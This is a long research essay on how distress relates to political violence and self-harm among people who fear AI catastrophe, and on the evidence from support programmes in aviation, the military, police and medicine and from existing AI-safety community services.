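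| Factor | Approval of violence | Willingness to use it | Actual violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.00 | – | – |
| Anxiety | 0.04 | – | – |
| Negative mood | 0.11 | 0.47 | – |
| Mental health problems in general | – | – | 0.16 |
| Weak attachment to society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Recent job loss | – | – | 0.37 |
| Approval of political violence | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
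| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Time in prison | – | – | 0.63 |

Depression and anxiety are very weak signs that someone approves of violence. A recent personal loss and the belief that violence is acceptable seem to matter more, but a criminal history matters at least as much as either. These are averages, which reveal little about any one person. Moreno-Gama, for example, had no criminal history, according to his lawyer. Wolfowicz and colleagues also note that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them violently.

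The figure for job loss is uncertain because it rests on only two estimates, which differed considerably. Also, seven of the twelve samples used to study actual violence compared terrorists with non-violent radicals, and a factor that separates those two groups may not separate terrorists from the public. Most of the other studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether a factor came before the outcome it was linked to. People who felt well supported by others were slightly less likely to approve of violence, with a correlation of −0.12. This is encouraging for advocates of welfare support, but it doesn't show that giving people more support would change their views.

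Clemmow and colleagues found that ordinary people reported an average of 5.3 stressful events, while researchers could find an average of only 3.2 in the lives of 125 lone actors. The ordinary people were more likely to have had a death in the family, money problems or chronic stress, while the lone actors were more likely to have recently lost a job, been through a crisis or become steadily angrier. The comparison probably overstates ordinary people's stress relative to that of lone actors, because ordinary people described their own lives, while the information about lone actors came from public sources, which may leave out events such as a broken promise.

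### When distress competes with belief

The figure that best supports the theory that distress leads to violence is a correlation of 0.47 between negative mood and willingness to use violence. It comes from only 786 people, and people in a bad mood may also differ in other ways. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the twelve strongest factors against each other in a survey of 10,407 people in 40 countries. They asked, for example, whether respondents would physically attack people who ridiculed their political party or religion.

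After the researchers accounted for overlap between factors, moral justification of violence was the strongest. Perceived discrimination and obsessive passion, a rigid commitment that controls the person, also stood out. Negative mood and anger mattered much less. Among 80 jihadist prisoners in Spain, moral justification and obsessive passion were again the strongest factors, while the link with discrimination was weak and uncertain.

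The result may be partly circular, because people who find violence easier to justify will be more willing to use it. The method could also hide a real effect of distress. If months of fear gradually persuade someone that violence is justified, the analysis may attribute their willingness to use it to that belief alone. Bélanger and colleagues say they didn't test such sequences, and they measured intentions rather than attacks.

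Even so, the result supports the moral argument against violence that Yudkowsky and others have made. It also suggests that asking whether someone thinks violence would be right is more useful than asking how upset they are. Difficulty in switching off from work, the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey, might sometimes reflect obsessive passion, but a researcher can work obsessively on AI without thinking it would be right to hurt someone.

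Threat assessors use the term "last resort" when a person seems to believe that violence is the only option left and must happen soon. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes a comparison of 30 violent American anti-government extremists with 28 who had committed only non-violent crimes. Signs of last resort were more common in the violent group, as were leakage (telling others about an intent to do harm), personal grievances and failed career ambitions. The full checklist of 18 signs, which includes last resort, classified 76% of the people correctly. That is far better than chance in a sample where about half the people were violent, but it would still produce many false alarms in a whole community, where very few people are violent.

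Distress may matter most when someone sees violence as a last resort. People can despair about AI for years without considering violence. The danger grows when they also think that violence is justified, that it might work, and that nothing else can work in time.

### Losing a place in a cause

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain political violence as a search for significance, the feeling that one matters and deserves respect. A failure, a humiliation or a chance to become a hero can set off the search. Whether it turns violent depends on how a person believes he can earn respect and on whether the people around him admire violence.

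This theory helps explain the lonely reader in *Death and Desperation* who dreams of saving humanity. It also adds a reason why expulsion can be dangerous. An expelled campaigner loses the work that made him feel important and the friends who admired him for doing it peacefully, and he may decide that only a drastic act will make him matter again. Kirchner's expulsion fits this description of loss, but no attack followed.

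Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested the theory in 2017 on almost 1,500 people in the United States who had committed ideologically motivated crimes or joined extremist groups. Those who had failed at work, had troubled relationships or had radical friends were more likely to have used violence, but those with radical relatives were not. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams found that people became more open to joining an extreme group, at least briefly, after other players ignored them in an online ball game.

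Direct measures of the search for significance have been weaker predictors. Wolfowicz and colleagues found correlations of only 0.14 with approval of violence and 0.11 with willingness to use it. The theory can also explain almost any attack afterwards, because nearly everyone has suffered a humiliation or wanted to be a hero, but it can't predict which expelled campaigner will become violent.

The theory implies that a job, a new role or a reconciliation with family might meet the same need as an attack. A group may have to keep a violent member away from its meetings and money, but a friend he trusts can still visit him and help him find another way to be useful. Lecturing him about how badly he has behaved could make the loss worse.

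### Fear of nuclear war

Earlier movements also expected catastrophe. On 8 December 1982, Norman Mayer, a 66-year-old who had protested outside the White House for months, parked a van beside the Washington Monument and said it was full of explosives, though it contained none. He wanted a national debate about banning nuclear weapons. Several visitors were trapped inside the monument until he let them leave. About ten hours after the siege began, he started to drive away, and police shot him dead.

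Mayer apparently thought that an ordinary protest would not make people listen in time. His threat terrified people and could have led to many deaths, but he was the only person who died. He was very unusual. Six months earlier, as many as a million people had marched peacefully in New York against nuclear weapons, and many of them believed that a war could kill their children.

The peace movement had its own form of welfare support. In the late 1970s, the American activist and Buddhist scholar Joanna Macy began running despair workshops, in which people talked about their fear and grief over nuclear war. Macy thought that people who hid these feelings became numb and passive. Participants described what they feared losing, listened to one another and then discussed what they could do. They didn't have to accept that the danger was exaggerated, which is also true of the therapy Greenberg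 recommends for people who fear AI.

There is no good evidence that the workshops prevented violence. Serious attacks by nuclear protesters were so rare that even a perfect programme could have prevented very few, and a man like Mayer might never have attended. The workshops still offer a precedent for discussing a possible apocalypse openly without reassuring people or urging them to do something extreme.

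Hope may have helped too. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw reported in 1983 that people who campaigned against nuclear war tended to think citizens could prevent it, whereas those who prepared shelters and supplies tended to think they could survive it. Politicians were also willing to discuss the campaigners' demand, and in 1983 the US House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Someone who fears AI but sees no comparable progress may find it harder to stay patient.

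### Fear of climate change

In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried, 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. If the respondents were typical of young people in those countries, well over 100 million share that belief, and almost none of them have attacked anybody.

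Climate anxiety often goes with lawful action. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed people in 32 countries in 2022. In 31 countries, people with more negative feelings about the climate had poorer mental wellbeing. They did more for the environment in their daily lives in 24 countries and were more likely to take part in climate protests in 12. The survey can't show whether worry led people to protest or protesting made them more worried.

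Support for radical action may depend more on how a person relates to the cause. Anne-Sophie Gousse-Lessard and colleagues studied 431 Canadians' passion for environmental causes, and Wolfowicz and colleagues later included this research in their review. People whose commitment fitted comfortably with the rest of their lives favoured ordinary methods, such as persuasion. People with an obsessive passion were also more accepting of radical methods. The Canadian study didn't measure attacks on people, and "radical" can cover much milder acts.

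Feeling powerless may also matter. Nicole Tausch and colleagues found in 2011 that, among German students opposed to tuition fees, those who doubted that their side could win were more willing to use illegal or violent tactics. The researchers suggested that people who doubt they can win might feel they have nothing to lose. A calm person who has given up on campaigning may therefore pose more risk than an anxious person who believes a campaign can succeed.

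In 2005 an FBI official told the US Senate that animal-rights and environmental extremists had claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 crimes since 1990, including arson. The crimes had caused extensive damage but killed nobody in the United States. Most of the activists were angry about animals or forests, and few expected human extinction, so they are only a rough guide to how people who fear AI might act.

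The climate comparison may also be too reassuring. Someone who expects a sudden AI catastrophe in 2028 has less time than a climate activist and, like Yudkowsky, may see less value in partial success. AI can seem to be the responsibility of a few people, which makes it easier to choose a target. Still, the nuclear and climate movements are strong evidence that large numbers of people can believe in a coming disaster without turning violent.

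### The greater danger of self-harm

Distress often accompanies political violence and probably contributes to some of it, but distress alone isn't enough to cause an attack, and it is a poor predictor of who will carry one out. An attacker must also blame somebody and decide that hurting them is right. People in despair can become a danger to themselves without doing either.

David Buckel and Wynn Bruce harmed themselves but nobody else. Buckel, a 60-year-old American lawyer who had won important cases for gay and transgender people, died by suicide in April 2018. He had written that he wanted his death to draw attention to environmental damage. Bruce, a 50-year-old photographer from Colorado, died in April 2022 after harming himself in Washington on Earth Day. Friends said he cared deeply about the climate. Buddhist teachers who knew him said they had not known of his plans and would have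 tried to stop him.

No single cause explains a suicide, and nobody can know how much fear for the planet contributed to these deaths. Both men had lives and relationships outside their concern for the environment. Calling such a death a noble sacrifice may encourage others in despair to see suicide as a way to help. In a 2020 review, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. A community that admires personal sacrifice has particular reason to be careful how it remembers such deaths.

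Suicidal thoughts are also far more common than political violence. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 0.6% said they had attempted it. At those rates, about 55 people in an AI safety workforce of 1,100 would seriously think about suicide each year, and six or seven would attempt it. The true numbers could be higher or lower, because nobody has published a good survey of suicide risk in the field. By comparison, only two people who feared an AI catastrophe are publicly known to have been accused of violence or threats of violence.

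Hopelessness is a particular concern and a reason to offer help, though it can't show who will die by suicide. In 1985 Aaron Beck and colleagues reported on 207 patients admitted to hospital because of suicidal thoughts. Over the next five to ten years, 14 died by suicide, and 91% of those who had completed a questionnaire about hopelessness had scored high on it. But Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 365 studies in 2017 and found that researchers could predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

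Suicidal distress and the risk of violence sometimes overlap. Kenyon and colleagues' review describes research that found despair and suicidal tendencies among lone political attackers and school shooters. Asking a friend about suicide may therefore occasionally uncover a plan to hurt others, though concern for the friend is reason enough to ask.

Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, although many people worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head. A friend can ask plainly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If the answer is yes, the friend can stay with the person, and they can call for help together. In the United States and Canada, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour, and in Britain and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123. If the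 person is in immediate danger, the friend should call the emergency services.

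## What support programmes in other professions have achieved

Asking a friend about suicide helps most when there is a source of support to direct them to. Airlines, armed forces, police forces and hospitals have spent decades trying to provide such support for staff who often fear losing their jobs if they admit to distress. Most of their programmes aimed to reduce suicide, sick leave or burnout. Unusually, the US Air Force also measured violence against other people.

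### A pilot who hid his illness

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. RNZ (2016) reported that a doctor had urged him weeks earlier to go to a psychiatric hospital, but that nobody told his employer.

The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, found that the Germanwings co-pilot had seen several clinicians. One doctor referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist a month before the crash, and diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before it. The psychiatrist prescribed an antidepressant, and eight days before the crash added other antidepressants and a sleeping aid. None of the clinicians alerted the authorities. German law let doctors break confidentiality to prevent an "imminent danger" but did not define the phrase. The BEA thought the doctors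 probably saw reporting him as riskier for themselves than staying silent.

Lubitz himself had reason to stay silent, because he would have lost his licence and his insurance would not have covered the lost income. The BEA concluded that pilots are less likely to report themselves when the personal consequences look worse than the danger of saying nothing. It wanted airlines to reduce the financial loss, and regulators to set out how pilots could fly on antidepressants under medical supervision. It also asked for clear rules on when doctors must report a dangerous patient, and for peer support groups at airlines.

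The last two proposals conflict, because peer support depends on confidentiality, while a pilot who expects his doctor to report him has a reason to avoid the doctor. The hope is that a pilot will talk to a colleague first, and that the colleague will persuade him to stop flying before a doctor has to intervene. That might have worked with Lubitz, but nobody can know. His case shows that access to treatment isn't enough, because he was already in treatment, as Daniel Moreno-Gama reportedly was before the attack on Sam Altman's home.

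### What pilots still conceal

Since February 2021, European Union rules have required airlines to give flight crew access to a confidential, "non-punitive" support programme. Typically, a pilot phones a trained colleague, who listens and can bring in a psychologist if the problem is too serious for the two of them to handle. Deliberate crashes are so rare that nobody could show whether the rules have prevented one. It is easier to find out whether pilots have become more open.

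*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,220 members of the country's main pilots' union, conducted in autumn 2022, more than a year and a half after the rule took effect. About 28% said they had concealed psychological symptoms from the doctor who certifies them as fit to fly, because they feared losing their certificate. Among those who answered the question, it was 36%.

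The pilots who hid symptoms were also in worse health. About 24% had scores that indicated an anxiety disorder, compared with 6% of those who hid nothing, so certifying doctors were missing symptoms in the pilots most likely to be ill. In the previous year, 114 pilots had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist, but only 21 had gone to an occupational or aviation doctor. More than half of the whole sample said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so wouldn't affect their careers.

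About a fifth of the union's members replied. There was no earlier survey to compare with, so concealment may have been even more common before the rule, but a support programme hadn't removed the fear.

The fear is at least as common in North America. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023) found that 56% of 3,765 American pilots and 55% of 1,405 Canadian pilots had avoided care because they feared losing their flying status. Avoidance included flying with new symptoms that the pilot thought a doctor should see, or not declaring a prescription. These were open internet surveys, which may have attracted pilots with a grievance, and they covered physical as well as mental health problems. Still, more than half of the respondents had avoided care even though both countries already let some pilots fly on approved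 antidepressants.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, acknowledges in *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation* that pilots and air traffic controllers do not trust it to handle medical applications fairly or quickly, "justified or not". Pressure for reform grew in late 2023, after prosecutors charged an off-duty pilot with trying to disable a passenger jet's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown. The FAA then set up an expert committee. Its first task, according to the *Mental Health ARC Final Report*, was to identify what stops people from reporting mental health problems.

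The FAA has since loosened its rules in small steps. In December 2025 it approved more antidepressants and cut the time a pilot must be stable on one before flying from six months to three, according to NATA's *FAA Expands Antidepressant Protocols* (2025). In May 2026 it added material encouraging pilots to seek counselling to its guide for the doctors who certify them. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) welcomed this as a sign that talking to a therapist would no longer be seen as a warning sign. But AVweb's *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide* noted that the certification rules hadn't changed, and that psychiatric medication still generally disqualified a pilot.

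In late September 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed two bills on aviation mental health. One, named after John Hauser, a student pilot who died by suicide in 2021, would speed up medical approvals and give the FAA's medical office more money (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). The other would make the FAA publish clear guidance on which medicines pilots can take. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* reports that under the current rules, even a change in antidepressant dose can ground a pilot for three months. The House of Representatives must also pass the bills, and no vote there had been reported by early December.

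AI safety researchers have no medical certificate to lose, but someone on a four-month fellowship who hopes for a reference may reason much as these pilots do, especially if the same person runs both the fellowship and the support scheme.

### The US Air Force programme

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, worried about a rising suicide rate, began a prevention programme for the whole service. According to NIMH's *Air Force Suicide Prevention Program Reduces Suicide Rate*, commanders learned when to send people to mental health services, and everyone, including civilian staff, received training in suicide prevention. Senior leaders repeatedly told airmen that seeking help was a sign of strength.

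Two of the programme's eleven initiatives were for people accused of wrongdoing. After questioning a suspect, investigators had to hand him over to his commander or supervisor in person, so that he didn't leave alone. Airmen who faced disciplinary charges and seemed suicidal could talk to a clinician without the conversation being used against them. Sam Kirchner had no similar support in the days after Stop AI expelled him.

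Kerry Knox and colleagues evaluated the programme in 2003 by comparing airmen who served between 1997 and 2002 with those who served between 1990 and 1996. *United States Air Force Suicide Prevention Program*, a summary of the research, gives these results:

| Outcome | Fall in risk |
|---|---|
| Severe family violence | 54% |
| Homicide | 51% |
| Suicide | 33% |
| Moderate family violence | 30% |
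| Accidental death | 18% |

A programme designed to prevent suicide also seems to have made people less dangerous to others. This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone who hopes that welfare support prevents violence.

However, Knox and colleagues compared the Air Force only with its own past, and the whole country was becoming less violent. The average US homicide rate was about a third lower in 1997–2002 than in 1990–1996, which could account for most of the 51% fall in homicide. The statistical evidence for that fall was also borderline. If the figure came from records of how airmen died, it counts victims rather than perpetrators. Violence against American women by their partners fell by about half between 1993 and 2001, so the family violence figures may largely reflect a national trend too.

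The fall in suicide is harder to attribute to a national trend, because the national rate fell by only about a tenth between the two periods. Some of the remaining fall may be a return to normal, since the Air Force acted when suicides were unusually frequent. To account for this, Knox, Pflanz and colleagues (2010), in *The US Air Force suicide prevention program*, used data from 1981 to 2008, including 16 years from before the programme. The fall was smaller, at about 21%, but it lasted through 2008 except for one year, according to Medical Xpress' *Prevention Program Linked to Fewer Air Force Suicides* (2010). In that year, 2004, bases were also carrying out the programme less thoroughly. A national trend wouldn't depend on how thoroughly they did so, so this is useful evidence that the programme helped, though it comes from only one year.

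The improvement did not last. *The Airman's Edge Project* reports that the Air Force's suicide rate rose from 9.1 per 100,000 in 2001 to 20.5 in 2015. Years of war and a rising national suicide rate probably contributed, but the programme was evidently not strong enough to offset them.

*A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* reports that suicides in Israel's armed forces also fell, by almost half between 2006 and 2014, but this is again a before-and-after comparison. Gad Lubin and colleagues were able to look at one measure separately. In 2006 the army stopped many soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends, and the suicide rate fell by 40%. Most of the fall came at weekends, with no significant change on weekdays. A general improvement in morale would have reduced weekday suicides too. The best evidence for any single measure in these military programmes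 is therefore for restricting access to weapons, which involves no counselling. Britain's threat assessors also dealt with the weapon first when they arranged for police to remove a man's shotgun before anyone treated his psychosis.

The AI safety community is too small to repeat such studies in. If 1,100 people had an annual suicide rate of 13 per 100,000, a programme that cut it by a third would prevent about one death every 21 years. At $300,000 a year, the programme would cost roughly $6 million per death prevented, which US regulators would consider worth paying. At $3 million a year, it would cost more than $60 million per death prevented and would need other benefits to justify it.

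### Trained peers on warships and in police forces

Trauma Risk Management, or TRiM, is a peer support scheme that began in Britain's Royal Marines. Ordinary members of a unit learn to interview colleagues a few days after a traumatic event and again about a month later. They go through a list of risk factors, such as whether the person is drinking more or feels to blame. They don't offer therapy, but they refer anyone who isn't recovering to someone who can.

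Greenberg, Langston and colleagues (2010), in *A cluster randomized controlled trial to determine the efficacy of Trauma Risk Management*, tested the scheme on 12 Royal Navy warships, six of them randomly chosen to use it. After 12 to 18 months, they found no significant change in mental health or stigma on either set of ships. The ships with TRiM functioned modestly better as organisations. Few traumatic events happened on the ships, so the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit.

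A later review, *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* (2026), found little support for TRiM's effect on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, anxiety or drinking. The main exception comes from the English county of Cumbria, where a gunman killed 12 people in June 2010. Hunt, Jones and colleagues, in *Oral and Posters, June 7*, examined records of 723 police officers and staff linked to the incident, many of whom had a TRiM interview. The review reports that TRiM was associated with less sickness absence. The interviews were not randomly assigned, but the officers who had them had seen the worst of the killings, which should have made their sickness absence higher.

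From 1997 the Montreal police trained all officers to recognise suicidal colleagues, gave supervisors and union representatives extra training, and set up a telephone line answered by fellow officers. Brian Mishara and Normand Martin reported in 2012 that the force's suicide rate had fallen from about 30 per 100,000 to about 6 over twelve years, while the rate in other Quebec police forces had risen slightly. That comparison makes this stronger evidence than the Air Force's. But Montreal had only about 4,000 officers, so the fall amounts to roughly one fewer death a year, and a few more or fewer deaths would change the result considerably.

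The best test of peer support itself comes from Air Force trainees. In *Effect of the Wingman-Connect Upstream Suicide Prevention Program for Air Force Personnel*, Wyman, Pisani and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned classes, with 1,485 trainees in total, to either a stress management course or a course in which classmates practised supporting each other. A month later, the trainees who had practised supporting each other had less severe suicidal thoughts and fewer symptoms of depression, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. After six months, the difference in depression was smaller and the difference in suicidal thoughts was no longer clear. Because the comparison group also took a course, attention alone doesn't explain the benefit.

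*Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries*, a 2020 review, found three randomised trials of peer support among emergency and health workers, all with favourable results. But each trial measured a different outcome, and one measured how often people used peer support, which doesn't show that it helped them.

Colleagues may notice trouble that a person denies. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots* cites evidence that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about other pilots'. In the studies covered by *Mental health and help seeking among trauma-exposed emergency service staff*, emergency workers thought peer support suited them, but they doubted that peers would be competent or keep what they heard confidential, and some feared looking weak. These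 worries would be stronger in the AI safety community, where a person's colleagues may also be their housemates or review their grant applications.

### Help that may do harm

In the 1980s and 1990s it became common to send counsellors to everyone involved in a disaster within hours or days. The counsellors asked people to describe what had happened and how they felt, and told them which reactions to expect. This seemed obviously kind, and employers adopted it long before anyone had tested it properly.

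Trials of single-session debriefing after trauma were disappointing. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, first published a negative review of it in 1997, and most treatment guidelines turned against routine use, according to *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress following a traumatic* summarises a later version of the review, by Suzanna Rose and colleagues. Six of the review's 11 trials found no difference and two found harm, and the trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm. In one trial, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues offered debriefing to burn patients. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, which may explain part of the gap.

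*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that debriefing may do harm because most people recover from a shock without treatment, and going over the event again can interfere with that recovery. Supporters objected that they had designed debriefing for teams who faced danger together, whereas the trials mostly involved individuals, such as survivors of car crashes and women who had miscarried. In 2023, *Revisiting the debriefing debate* addressed this objection with a meta-analysis limited to trauma at work, and still found no consistent benefit.

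*Deployment-related mental health support* reports that NATO countries and their allies in Afghanistan had all formally abandoned single-session debriefing. Commanders went over the facts of an incident with their units, made sure that people had rest, food, clean clothes and the company of friends, and watched for anyone who wasn't recovering.

This evidence counts against calling a whole office together the morning after an attack and asking everyone to share their feelings, but not against listening to someone who wants to talk, or therapy for someone who is ill. The trials apply only loosely to fear of an AI catastrophe, which has no single event behind it. But Joanna Macy's despair workshops had some of the same appeal as debriefing, and they don't appear to have been tested in a comparable trial. Anyone who copies them should check for harm as well as ask participants whether they liked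 the workshop.

### Changing the doctor or changing the job

Hospitals have tried to reduce burnout by teaching staff to cope better, through mindfulness, therapy or resilience training. They have also tried changing the work, by altering shifts, reducing workloads or removing paperwork.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Maria Panagioti and colleagues covered 20 comparisons from controlled studies, with 1,550 doctors in total. Programmes aimed at individual doctors reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, and those aimed at the organisation reduced it by 0.45. On those averages, a doctor who had coping training would be less burned out than an untreated doctor about 55% of the time, and a doctor whose job had changed would be less burned out about 62% of the time. Most of the organisational changes were modest, such as different shift patterns.

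The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the results come from different studies in different hospitals, and few researchers have randomly assigned staff to one approach or the other. Coping skills do help somewhat. A 2023 Cochrane review by Sietske Tamminga and colleagues covered 117 studies of programmes aimed at individual health workers. It found that these programmes may reduce stress for up to a year, but their effects after that were unclear.

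Fewer trials have tested changes to the job itself. In 2011 Naeem Ali and colleagues studied intensive care specialists who worked either two weeks without a break or the same two weeks with a colleague covering the weekend. The doctors were less burned out when they had the weekend off, and their patients did no worse. Mark Linzer and colleagues (2015) randomly chose some of 34 primary care clinics to improve their workflow or communication. Burnout eased for 22% of clinicians in those clinics and 7% in the others. Kristine Olson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of 263 American clinicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39% in the 30 days after they began using software that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. This suggests that paperwork contributes substantially to burnout, but the evidence is weaker because the study had no comparison group and lasted only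 a month.

Outside medicine, the results for coping programmes are worse. William Fleming (2024) analysed surveys of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations and found that people who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness or wellbeing apps were no better off than colleagues who hadn't. Participants may have been more stressed to begin with, so the programmes could have helped them a little. But employers have no good reason to expect much from a meditation app if deadlines stay the same.

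If the same holds in AI safety, longer contracts and cover for people on leave may help exhausted staff more than the resilience sessions that some forum posts propose. The reportedly overstretched testers at the UK AI Security Institute look like an obvious group to try this with. Neither measure would help frightened people who have no job in the field.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

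The military and police programmes that reported large falls in suicide all had the backing of senior people, trained colleagues to look out for each other, and gave people in trouble access to a clinician. Some also protected people from punishment for asking for help. Each programme introduced these features together, so its overall result can't show which of them mattered. Evidence for each feature has to come from elsewhere.

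Access to a clinician has the strongest evidence. In 2015 David Rudd and colleagues tested a short course of cognitive behavioural therapy with 152 soldiers who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to die. Over two years, about 14% of those who had the course attempted suicide, compared with 40% of those who had only the usual care. In 2017 Craig Bryan and colleagues tested a much quicker method, in which each soldier worked with a clinician to write a crisis plan on a card, listing personal warning signs, things that helped and people to call. Within six months 5% of them had attempted suicide, compared with 19% of soldiers who had only promised to stay safe. Both trials were small, but the crisis plan takes only a quarter of an hour and is easy to copy.

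There is also some evidence that treatment reduces violence. Seena Fazel and colleagues followed more than 80,000 Swedish patients who had taken antipsychotic drugs or mood stabilisers, and reported in 2014 that they committed 45% fewer violent crimes during periods on antipsychotics than during periods without. The study compared each patient with themselves, so differences in upbringing or character can't explain the result. But some patients may have stopped taking the drugs because their lives were already getting worse, and findings about ordinary assaults may not apply to planned political attacks. Still, prompt treatment is more likely than any written argument to help a person who is psychotic and frightened of AI.

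*The Airman's Edge Project* reports that fewer than a quarter of US service members who died by suicide had used outpatient mental health or addiction services in the previous 90 days. Trained peers are meant to help more people reach treatment. The Air Force trial showed that they can ease distress for a while. It is plausible that they also get people to clinicians in time, but there is still little evidence for this.

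Leadership backing plausibly helps a programme succeed, and the Air Force's bad year in 2004 fits the idea that programmes weaken when leaders lose interest. But nobody seems to have compared the same programme with and without senior support. That comparison would be hard to make, since a commander who opposed a programme would probably not let researchers in.

Many people fear that seeking help will harm their careers, but the benefit of protecting them from career penalties is less well documented. About a tenth of the British force in Iraq in 2009 wanted extra support, and most of those feared that asking for it would damage their careers and reputations, according to *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*. But a 2015 review of military research by Marie-Louise Sharp and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who expected more stigma were less likely to seek help. This may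 be because people in the worst distress fear the consequences most but need help too badly to wait.

Researchers could use the FAA's recent changes to test whether people come forward when they have less to lose by doing so. Before the changes, American and Canadian pilots avoided care at almost exactly the same rate. If researchers repeat the survey in a few years and avoidance has fallen only in the United States, that would be good evidence that they do.

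## What the AI safety community has built and what it lacks

European airlines must offer their pilots confidential support, but nobody has to offer it to people who work on AI risk or are distressed by it. These people can turn to a few small services, mostly run by volunteers and mostly designed for effective altruists in general. Some have probably helped people with low mood or poor concentration, but none was founded to help someone who might hurt another person.

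### Directories and advice

The EA (effective altruism) Mental Health Navigator began as a pilot in October 2019. It published a list of recommended resources, and a volunteer met people individually, asked about their needs, location and insurance, and looked for suitable care. In a survey of the movement, 30% of 303 respondents had thought they could benefit from such a service, according to Mental Health Navigator (2025).

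*Mental Health Navigator Updates* reports that about 90 people in the survey had expressed interest in the service, but only 26 had contacted it by the time one volunteer handed the job to the next. Of the six who filled in a feedback form, one rated the service 5 out of 5, four rated it 4 and one rated it 3. They evidently found it useful, but nobody measured whether their health improved.

The Navigator later trained volunteers to give one-to-one "mental health first aid". This advisory service opened to everyone in September 2023 and closed for good in early 2024. Most of the volunteers had moved to new jobs, the charity couldn't afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement, and the trustee who ran the service couldn't keep it going alone. Ten replacements would have cost at most £5,000. Money was a small part of the problem, though, because two trustees were also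 going through personal crises.

Two websites remain. One lists free or cheap resources for anyone, and the other lists therapists and coaches for effective altruists. The Navigator's staff considered replacing the advisers with a chatbot but weren't sure it would help, and some people who fear AI might not want to confide in a chatbot.

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) also gives LessWrong readers a collection of essays about living with the fear of AI catastrophe. Scammell and DivineMango compiled it after "Death with Dignity" appeared and added more essays in April 2023. Some of the essays recommend acceptance and others determination. One compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. Scammell and DivineMango warn that essays about taking heroic responsibility may crush readers who already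 feel overburdened, and they tell anyone who may be in crisis to consult a professional. The collection is free and available at any hour, even to someone who has never spoken to anyone in the community. But nobody will know if a frightened reader gets worse, and the reader has to choose among dozens of essays.

PauseAI's volunteers can get advice from each other. One longtime volunteer tells every newcomer that ordinary treatments for anxiety and grief still work when the fear is about the end of the world, and that taking action tends to reduce anxiety. The volunteer also advises anyone in an acute crisis to put getting well first, because other people will carry on the work. The volunteer had broken down in tears after a year of growing dread, then started a local group and found that handing out leaflets was fun. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* expresses the hope that PauseAI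 US can be a place where people support each other through a long campaign and still live good lives.

Telling people to act fits Greenberg's point that useful activity relieves dread, but it could be dangerous advice for someone who has given up on peaceful methods. *Death and Desperation* raised the same worry about telling people to "do something". A newcomer needs to hear which actions the group means and that it is all right to stop.

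The newest project is the Frontier Therapist Network, which a clinician announced on 7 December 2026. *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) offers licensed therapists two free online classes in January 2027 and plans a public directory of those who complete them. The project focuses on California, New York and London. The network should help patients who are tired of spending their first few sessions explaining AI. There are no results yet, and two classes probably can't teach a therapist to assess a threat. The announcement also doesn't promise patients lower fees.

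### Peer-led therapy groups

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch foundation set up in 2023, runs the service with the most evidence. In its CBT Lab, four to six people meet online for 90 minutes a week and practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. A trained volunteer, supervised by a clinical psychologist, leads each group. Rethink Wellbeing (2026) asks participants for four to five hours a week over twelve weeks. The programme is free, apart from a deposit of up to $200 that people get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. More than 230 people have taken part, including staff of the Centre for AI Safety.

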